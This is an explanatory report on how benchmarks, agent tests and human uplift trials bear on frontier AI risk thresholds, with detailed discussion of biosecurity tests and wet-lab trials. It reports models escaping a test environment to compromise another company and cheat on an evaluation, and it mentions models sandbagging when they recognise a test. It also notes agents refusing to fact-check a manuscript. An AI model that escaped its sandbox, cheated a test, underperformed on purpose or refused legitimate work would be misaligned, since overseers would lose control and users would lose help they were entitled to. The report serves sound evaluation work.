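# Which measurements should inform frontier AI risk frameworks, and how well they predict real-world harm

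## How test results are meant to bear on harm

Frontier AI risk frameworks are written policies that tie what an AI model can do to the safeguards it must have. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models. The policies deal with severe harms, most often from biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that take over AI research. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how they define their thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how its practices line up with the California act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

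The basic form is a conditional promise that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls this an if-then commitment. The threshold is the level of capability at which the safeguards become required. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the model required stronger safeguards.

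The "if" is nearly always about capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common type in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), and calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that the frameworks set thresholds for what models can do and none for the risk itself. It contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator limits the dangerous event itself by requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The objection is slightly too sweeping, since Meta's framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to whether a model would uniquely enable them. But even Meta measures the model, and the case for acting on the result depends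 on everything that lies between the model and the outcome.

### The chain from score to harm

A threat model describes who could cause which harm with a model, and through which steps. For deliberate misuse, the steps fall roughly into five stages. First, the model must be able to give the help the plan needs. Second, that help must reach the user despite refusals, filters and account bans. Third, the user must intend harm and go ahead. Fourth, the remaining practical steps, such as obtaining materials and equipment and doing the hands-on work, must succeed. Fifth, society's defences, such as software patches, DNA order screening and hospitals, must fail to stop or contain the result.

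*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same thing as a ladder leading up to a gate. Everyone starts at least partway up, but a state laboratory already has money, staff and infrastructure, while a novice has very little. A model adds some of the missing rungs. It may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges. The same model can therefore create very different levels of risk depending on who uses it.

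The chain needs adjusting when the model itself is the actor. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. No person had planned that attack. In such cases the third stage concerns the model's own conduct, which a count of malicious people would not include.

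The candidate measurements cover different stages in the chain from a model's abilities to real-world harm. Question-and-answer tests measure what a model knows about hazardous subjects. Tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, measure what a model can carry out. They are often run in a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. Refusal tests measure refusal robustness, which is how reliably a model and its filters decline harmful requests when users try to get around them. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the corresponding property is tamper resistance, which is how well the safeguards survive deliberate changes to the model. Trials of people working with and without a model reach further along the chain, because the participants have to do at least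 part of the work themselves. Records of real-world misuse provide evidence about who is attempting harm, and expert forecasts are meant to cover the whole chain.

The table sets these against the five stages. Its probabilities are inventions for the sake of the arithmetic.

| Stage | Measurements that bear on it | Invented probability | Largest possible effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can give the help | Question-and-answer tests; tests of agents | 0.5 | 2 times |
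| The help gets past the safeguards | Tests of refusals; tampering experiments | 0.4 | 2.5 times |
| The person means harm and goes ahead | Records of misuse | 0.2 | 5 times |
| The remaining practical steps succeed | Trials of people with and without a model | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Society's defences fail | No test of the model; expert forecasts | 0.3 | 3.3 times |

Take one would-be attempt: a person who is considering a particular attack and has a model to hand. If each figure is the probability of a stage given that the earlier ones have gone the attacker's way, the probability that the attempt ends in harm is

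0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0012,

or 12 in 10,000. Now suppose that a new model does far better on tests of capability, and the first figure rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The total becomes 0.00216, which is 1.8 times as high. Suppose instead that the new model is so good at guiding people through hands-on work that the fourth figure rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The total becomes 0.006, five times the original.

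Both changes add 0.4 to a stage's probability, but their effects differ because moving a stage from p to p′ multiplies the total by p′/p. Since no probability can exceed 1, this factor is at most 1/p, the limit shown in the last column of the table. The stage with the lowest probability is the bottleneck, and a measurement is most useful when it can detect changes there. In this example, a knowledge test could reach saturation, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them, while the total had at most doubled.

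Different harms have different bottlenecks. CSIS notes that cyber operations take place entirely online, where models can act directly, whereas work in the life sciences requires materials and laboratories. If the fourth stage is set to 0.8 instead of 0.1, as a crude stand-in for an attack with no physical side, the total becomes 0.0096, and better practical help can raise it by at most a quarter. The jump in capability from 0.5 to 0.9 still multiplies the total by 1.8, but it now adds 0.0077 to the probability of harm instead of 0.00096, so the same test result deserves about eight times the weight. This is a good reason to follow CSIS's advice that an evaluation should state, along with a score, the outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model weakens and which constraints remain.

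The example makes two assumptions that fail in real cases. The first is that the stages are independent, so one figure can change while the other four stay fixed. A model with more scientific skill is likely to troubleshoot better too, which would raise two stages together. The second is that all attackers are alike. Suppose one in five is skilled, always gets past the safeguards and succeeds at the practical steps 30% of the time, while the rest get past the safeguards 25% of the time and succeed at the practical steps 5% of the time. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.1, but because the skilled attackers are more likely to clear both stages, the true total is 0.0021, compared with the 0.0012 that multiplying the averages gives.

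The other assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a sequence of events, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the size of the harm. They split the frequency into the number of actors and the attempts each makes in a year, because a model may both draw in more people and let each of them try more often. In the example, raising the number of would-be attempts from 1,000 to 5,000 a year raises the average number of harmful events from 1.2 to 6, even though the probability of success at each stage stays the same.

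Deciding how finely to divide the chain takes judgement. Murray and colleagues found that narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a benchmark. They also warn that each extra step can leave out routes to harm that nobody thought of, and that multiplying estimates from experts who imagine different mechanisms can produce a result that describes no coherent attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies their method to nine cyber scenarios and acknowledges the limits of a first attempt. The five-stage version here helps show which evidence bears on which stage, but it is far too coarse to yield a risk estimate.

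### Uplift and validity

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other tools available, such as the internet. The comparison matters because a determined person could do some of the work without any model. Uplift is often summarized as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. ("Risk" in statistics means the probability of any outcome, including success.) If 20 of 100 people succeed with a model and 10 of 100 succeed without one, the risk ratio is 2. The risk ratio is p′/p in the example above, so a trial that captured a whole stage of the chain would directly give the factor by which the total changes, though the ratio alone would not show the starting level.

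Some studies report an odds ratio instead, where odds are successes divided by failures. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* cautions that an odds ratio of two does not mean that the risk has doubled. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. If, say, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have succeeded, a risk ratio of 2.7.

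A test result's external validity is how far it holds outside the test conditions. Its predictive validity is how well it forecasts the later outcome it is meant to warn about. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), which takes the term "predictive validity" from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, argues that evaluators should prioritize this kind of validity because safety work requires prediction. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it for deployed systems as whether a score predicts performance in real use.

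Tests on a cyber range illustrate the difference between external and predictive validity. A successful break-in on the range has external validity if the model can also break into comparable real networks that people are actively defending. The score has predictive validity if higher-scoring models are later involved in more attacks, or worse ones. Either can fail separately. A model might be as capable in the field as on the range and still add little harm, because few criminals adopt it or because defenders use it to patch faster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats the step from evaluation results to real-world harm as unsolved. Real tasks are hard to reproduce in tests because they often have vague goals, outcomes that are hard to measure, and surroundings that respond to what the model does.

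### Why nobody can check a test against catastrophes

The direct way to establish predictive validity would be to compare past scores with past catastrophes, but no such record exists for the gravest harms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) faces a related problem. It drops one standard kind of validity, agreement with an established measure, because no gold-standard measure exists for what it examines.

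A quiet record offers less comfort than it seems to. Medical researchers meet the problem when a small trial turns up no side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple expression for the rates that remain plausible. Let p be the yearly probability of a catastrophe, and suppose that the years are alike and independent. The probability of three quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)³. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this falls to 0.05:

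p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

Three years without an event are thus compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly probability as high as 63%. The better-known "rule of three" estimates this upper limit as three divided by the number of observations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that the rule holds only for samples above 30, so the 100% it gives for three years is not reliable.

This does not mean that 63% is likely. Other evidence matters too, and Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets a ceiling of sorts. The calculation shows only that the quiet years are weak evidence on their own. It would take 29 quiet years to bring the limit below 10%, and about 300 to bring it below 1%, and the models would have to stay the same throughout. Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If a developer adds protections after a high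 score and nothing happens, the warning may have been false, or it may have been correct and the protections effective.

Researchers therefore turn to intermediate outcomes, which happen often enough to measure. The kinds of evidence differ mainly in which outcome they use. Benchmarks measure correct answers or finished tasks, trials measure what participants manage to write or do in the lab, and incident records cover actual frauds and intrusions, most of them far short of catastrophe. Forecasts rest only on judgement until their date arrives and the outcome is known. The closer the outcome is to the harm, the fewer stages of the chain researchers have to assume, but the data are usually scarcer and more expensive.

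A study's result can depend on which outcome it measures. CSIS contrasts the study of written protocols with a trial in which 153 participants worked in a wet lab, a laboratory for handling biological materials. The trial tested models from mid-2025 and found no significant effect on completing a multistage task. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, so the result does not prove that there was none. Still, it means that success at writing a protocol can't safely be taken as evidence of success at carrying one out.

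### Showing a danger and ruling it out

A developer may run a test to show that a dangerous capability is present or to establish that it is absent. Establishing absence is much harder, for reasons Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Success on a task sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failure sets no upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with different prompts, better tools or further training. Trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can change results greatly. One model went from exploiting 5% of a class of software flaws to 71% when other researchers improved the tools around it.

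How much a failed test should lower the estimated probability of a capability depends on the quality of the elicitation. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability. If the test would expose the capability 95% of the time when it is there, and the model fails, the probability drops to about 5%. If elicitation is poor and the test would expose the capability only half the time, the same failure lowers the probability only to 33%. The score is identical in both cases, so a reader cannot judge the quality of the elicitation from it.

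For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators need to find only what attackers could find. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further for the task. But if the weights are made public or stolen, attackers have nearly the same advantages, and state attackers may be more capable than the evaluators even when the weights are secure. The argument is much weaker for a model that acts on its own, since the model might use abilities that no evaluator drew out, or perform poorly on purpose when it recognises a test.

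Because the stages are multiplied together, a scenario can be ruled out by showing that a single stage stays near zero, whereas showing that it is dangerous means showing that every stage can succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers use this in a *bottleneck assessment*, where they ask experts which missing ability blocks a path to harm and test whether the model supplies it. If wet-lab skill is what holds novices back, and novices with the model still perform well below experts, the developer can argue that the path remains blocked. This argument depends on choosing the right bottleneck. A model that fails at devising novel threats may help in some way that nobody tested, and an attacker could combine two models that each fail separately.

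In a *relative assessment*, the developer compares a new model with an earlier one on benchmarks and concludes that the risk is acceptable if the new model is weaker than one already judged safe. This takes days, doesn't require naming a bottleneck, and suits models behind the frontier. However, any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one. The comparison is also much less informative for a model that surpasses its predecessors, because near a threshold a small gain in score could correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability.

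The Forum's most demanding method is a *threat simulation*, in which participants such as novices work through a long stretch of a safe imitation of the scenario, some with the model and some without. It covers several stages at once and doesn't require testers to guess which stage is the bottleneck. However, the organisers provide a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find, and a small sample can hide a real effect. The Forum still considers the method the most direct measure of risk widely available, but it reports no agreed way to turn the result into a probability of harm. Researchers have begun to explore combining the measured uplift with the number of potential actors, their likelihood of pursuing harm and their chances of success under real conditions, but a test of the model provides none of these last three figures.

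## Question-and-answer tests of hazardous knowledge

A question-and-answer test asks a model a fixed set of questions and counts the correct answers. It helps assess the first stage of the chain, whether the model can give the help an attack needs. Developers repeatedly use three of these tests in their assessments of biological risk: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Their makers designed them for different purposes, which affects how their scores can be interpreted.

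### How the tests work

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants drew up threat models, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The test was also meant to help researchers practise "unlearning", the removal of selected knowledge from a model.

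The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure how useful models could be to working biologists, and its questions are not about weapons. Its tasks include finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases and planning experiments that join pieces of DNA. Its troubleshooting questions put a deliberate error in a laboratory protocol, describe the failed result and ask the model to find the cause. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor, gives a changed incubation temperature as an example of such an error.

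VCT is the most relevant of these tests to concerns about weapons. It tests practical virology, including know-how that laboratory workers share in conversation but seldom write down. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the pandemic-prevention group SecureBio, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

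An invented example about bread shows how the formats differ. A question in the style of WMDP might ask which gas makes dough rise, and offer oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and hydrogen. A question in the style of VCT describes a problem and lists statements to judge:

> A baker stirs dried yeast into boiling water, adds flour and salt, and leaves the dough in a warm kitchen. Three hours later it has not risen. Which statements are correct?
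>
> A. The boiling water probably killed the yeast.
> B. Leaving the dough there for another three hours would probably make it rise.
> C. Repeating the recipe with lukewarm water would test the most likely explanation.
> D. More salt would have made the dough rise faster.
> E. Stirring some of the same yeast into lukewarm sugar water would show whether it was alive to begin with.

The answer is A, C and E, and a model that chose only A and C would get no credit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, writes this exact-match rule as

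Accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model selected. The bracket counts as 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

Scores under this rule understate a model's knowledge. Blind guessing earns 25% on WMDP but only about 3% on a question like the one above, which has 31 possible selections. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, a model scoring 22% would be judging about 81% of individual statements correctly, and a model scoring 44% about 89%. A fairly modest improvement in judgement can therefore double the score.

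The human baselines need similar care. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that experts score about 60% on WMDP. On VCT, expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave each of them only questions from their declared specialties. LAB-Bench also compares models with humans, but Laurent and colleagues repeat a caution about the comparison for DNA-joining experiments, where models have overtaken people.

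### Why the questions are proxies

None of these tests includes questions that directly cover how to make a weapon, because a public answer key would help an attacker. Li and colleagues chose knowledge that comes before the dangerous step, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. Experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers also reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls. SecureBio likewise left the most hazardous virology out of VCT.

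Li and colleagues checked whether their public biology questions were a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge by using 122 questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They tested two open-weight models before and after unlearning, and each model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones both times. The public scores were 66% and 76% before unlearning and around 30% afterwards. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, but it comes from only two models. It also only compares one set of exam questions with another, so it doesn't show whether either set predicts what someone could do with the model.

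### Scores and saturation

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT and beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched to their specialties. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert's score.

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol beat all previously tested models on three of the four knowledge tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The four tests are VCT; the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider especially worrying; the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine methods; and World-Class Biology, which asks for written answers on subjects that very few specialists know.

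Downloadable models are not far behind. In November 2026 Reflection published results for its own model Beam and 12 other open-weight models:

| Test | Human reference | Best of the 13 open-weight models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, all questions | 22.1% | – | 52.0% |
| Virology, text-only questions, 2026 edition | 21.1% | 56.4% | – |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
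| World-Class Biology | 14% | 47.9% | 53.2% |

The virology results have separate rows because Reflection used a newer edition and left out the questions with images. In the other rows, small differences between the last two columns mean little, since two organisations ran the tests. The human figures are rough, because experts often answered only questions suited to them.

A model can outscore experts on a test without saturating it. WMDP is already saturated. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored about 87% on it. Much of LAB-Bench is nearly saturated too, though its database questions remain hard. Accuracy falls by 26 to 46 percentage points on LABBench2, which uses open answers instead of multiple choice and includes more realistic materials.

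Models can still improve on the best VCT scores, but perhaps by less than the gap to 100% implies. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and if the key is wrong on some of them, a perfect model would score below 100%. The top scores on the pathogen test are already close together. Five open-weight models scored within one percentage point of each other, which is one question on a 100-question test.

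*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, uses item response theory to identify which questions still give information about a model's ability. This method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a simple version, the information from a question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so it takes about 13 easy questions to give as much information as one that the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The study found that many biology tasks now give evaluators little information, but a harder group still separates models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think matter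 for real-world risk.

### Does a high score show danger?

The case that question-and-answer scores predict real-world harm is strongest for VCT. An untrained attacker would get stuck in the laboratory, where experienced colleagues normally help. A model that outperforms virologists at diagnosing failed experiments could replace those colleagues. AI Frontiers argues that this answers the complaint that high WMDP scores reflect only theoretical knowledge.

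For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Meta had published some testing, but the reviewers found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They considered VCT much more informative than the other two common tests, WMDP and LAB-Bench. They thought many WMDP questions resembled science-quiz questions, and they questioned what spotting LAB-Bench's planted errors measures, since a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

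Ho and Berg were also wary of reading too much into VCT, because written questions can't test manual skill or access to a laboratory and equipment. They did not treat these objections as decisive, since expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that companies' tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but did make the danger plausible. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 on the ground that it could not clearly rule out the danger. Evidence too weak to prove a danger can still justify a precaution, so whether it is sufficient depends on which standard a framework uses.

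Beating virologists on VCT also may not make a model a better virologist. The answer key records what a few experts agreed on. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain the consensus of the whole field, while an individual scientist knows only part of it. The questions also come with the relevant details already picked out, and a novice may not notice which details matter. SecureBio accepts some of this objection but replies that tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where expert advice is needed. Only a trial with people can settle whether they do. The wet-lab trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on a multistage task, which is a reason for caution.

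A model also may not tell a user everything it knows. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on their chemical and biological knowledge, their resistance to persistent attempts to get harmful answers, and how usable their answers were when they complied. The correlations between these measures were weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Twelve models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but ranking models by knowledge is clearly a poor substitute for ranking them by danger.

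The main theme of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is the distance between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in or near biodefence. The review draws on hundreds of papers and considers benchmarks alongside trials with people, the screening of DNA orders, experiments with filtered training data, and developers' risk frameworks. Turner also encountered the gap between knowledge and access when trying to have AI agents check the manuscript's facts. Nearly every model refused, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

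### Does a low score show safety?

A low score is stronger evidence that a model can't help with misuse than a high score is that it can, because a single blocked stage is enough to stop an attacker who depends on the model. When they introduced WMDP, Li and colleagues argued that low-scoring models probably lack the knowledge to help with misuse, while high-scoring ones may still be unable to combine what they know into a working sequence of steps.

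A low score on a knowledge test can change a risk estimate more than a high score, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model would give novices dangerous help. Models that would give such help beat the experts on the test 95% of the time, and models that would not beat them 60% of the time. A high score then raises the estimate from 20% to 28%, while a low score cuts it to 3%. If models that would not give such help improve until they also beat the experts 95% of the time, a high score leaves the estimate at 20%, and only 5% of models score low.

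All 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored above the human reference on the pathogen test, so even developers well behind the frontier can seldom say that their model knows too little to be a concern.

A low score also has to reflect what the model knows. Reflection counts a refusal as a wrong answer on three of its four knowledge tests, so a model can score low on questions it could have answered. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test. Formatting can also lower a score. The instructions asked for answers in a template containing a dollar sign, and some models copied the sign literally. The software would have treated their clear answers as missing if Reflection had not corrected for this.

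Developers have partly shifted from claiming that a model knows little to claiming that it knows no more than its rivals. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, notes that the model's molecular biology score is about equal to that of human experts and no higher than those of similarly capable open models. Reflection's Beam came first on the pathogen test and tied for third on virology, yet Reflection rates its biological risk as "Limited", a category it defines partly by comparison with similar open-weight models. This comparison is somewhat reasonable, since an attacker who can already download an equally good model gains little from another. But it cannot show that the whole group is safe. If each release only needs to be close to the previous ones, small increases can add up to a level of hazardous knowledge that no developer would have accepted in a single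 release.

### The case for keeping the tests

Defenders of these tests can accept most of the criticism and still want to run them, because question sets take little expert time to run. Reflection put 13 models through each complete set three times, whereas SecureBio's open-ended examination of GPT-5.5 took three experienced scientists about 22 hours of conversation. Anyone with access to a model can easily repeat a test on every new version. Such testing has already filled some of the gaps that Ho and Berg found. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published no biological results by June 2025, but Reflection's comparison includes models from both.

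Ho and Berg themselves say that benchmarks are the only tests whose results are easy to compare across companies and over time, but this is true only when the test conditions match. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked company reports against a list of details that readers need to interpret a result. For any single test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered at most 5 of 19 items, even counting partial answers, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Google also used a version of SecureBio's virology questions with a single correct option, so its score was not comparable with the exact-match results. SecureBio now runs models from nine companies under identical settings and publishes the scores on a dashboard. These scores are a better basis for comparison than the companies' separate reports.

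The defenders also argue that knowledge is necessary for some attacks. A novice cannot carry out a complex biological project without knowing what to do when it goes wrong, so it matters whether a model can supply that knowledge, even if other obstacles remain. This argument is weaker for trained attackers, who already have much of the knowledge.

These arguments support using the tests as a first screen. If a model scores low without refusing to answer, evaluators can skip more expensive testing. A large increase in scores on questions that still distinguish between models is a reason to run a trial with people, or multi-step design tasks such as those in *ABC-Bench* (2026). A high score on a saturated test doesn't justify either, because almost every current model would get one.

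## Trials of people working with and without a model

A benchmark measures a model's answers, while a randomized uplift trial measures what people accomplish with one. Researchers give all participants the same task and randomly choose who may use a model and who may use only the internet. If participants chose their own group, the people most eager to use AI might also be the most capable. Random assignment evens out differences in skill, patience and prior knowledge on average, so in a large enough trial, researchers can attribute a gap between the groups to the model.

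Unlike question sets, these trials test the user as well as the model. A novice whose experiment has failed must describe the problem in a prompt, judge whether the reply makes sense and act on it, and may fail at any of these steps even when the model can answer correctly. The effect is called "uplift", but it can be negative (a risk ratio below 1), because some novices may follow confident bad advice from the model that they would not have found on the internet.

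The early trials dealt only with plans on paper. In 2024 RAND had small teams draft plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That year OpenAI also tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was significant.

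### Novices at a computer

Models have improved a great deal since then, and a trial of novices on computer-based problems found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology and pathogen tests that developers already run on models alone. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers.

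Two groups of novices took part. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models so that each person served as their own comparison. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long design or coding task each, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Those working with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one against another.

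Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The headline result is stated as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. The average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the pathogen test.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results, including the virology and pathogen tests. Experts still scored higher in routine molecular biology, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The experts could use any resource except models and colleagues, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the novices were compared with specialists working alone and fairly quickly.

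Models gave no benefit on one task set, a long virology design problem. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they removed the difficulty by giving every participant the key published paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If giving out the paper explains the result, some of the gain on other tasks came from finding the right source, and an attacker who already had the source would gain less.

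Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In molecular biology, models alone reached 49%, nearly twice the novices' score. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher, because novices lost marks when they overruled correct answers. Novices also had trouble telling when they were right, which matters because an attacker has no answer key. Participants who said they were completely certain were correct about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

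Almost 90% of participants with models wrote nothing to suggest that they had difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the absence of a complaint doesn't show how often a model refused or watered down an answer.

The gain in accuracy is too large to dismiss, but most of the written answers came from only ten people, so they are weak evidence about novices in general. The study also measured only scores on a computer-based test, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an urgent open question whether the gain carries over to physical laboratories.

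### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was an early attempt at that step. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. The results favoured the group with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a trial of ten people could have detected only a very large effect.

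Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what frontier AI can do in synthetic biology, ran a far larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants who attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they did not fully represent the general public.

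All participants received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use the then-leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous exchanges. The trial therefore measured how useful a model's help is once it gets past the safeguards, not whether it gets past them.

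Participants used low-risk materials to work on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a specified design (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, Active Site registered completion of all three as its main outcome. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

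| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five people without them. The P value is 0.759, so if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four. Most of the experts and forecasters surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) had expected the models to help more.

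Cell culture came closest to a clear benefit (P = 0.059), but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that P value makes it look. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and models had no effect, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one P value that low. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, against 62.5% of the group without a model (P = 0.025), but the people who persevered in each group were no longer a random selection. Evidence for a benefit also includes the model group succeeding about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

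The model group's advantage was more consistent in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, and a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. The researchers therefore analysed only the furthest step each person reached, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability of a real benefit, depending on the task.

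### What nine completions can show

The precision of a risk ratio depends on how many people succeed, and in this trial that matters far more than how many enrolled. A standard approximation gives the uncertainty as

s = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂),

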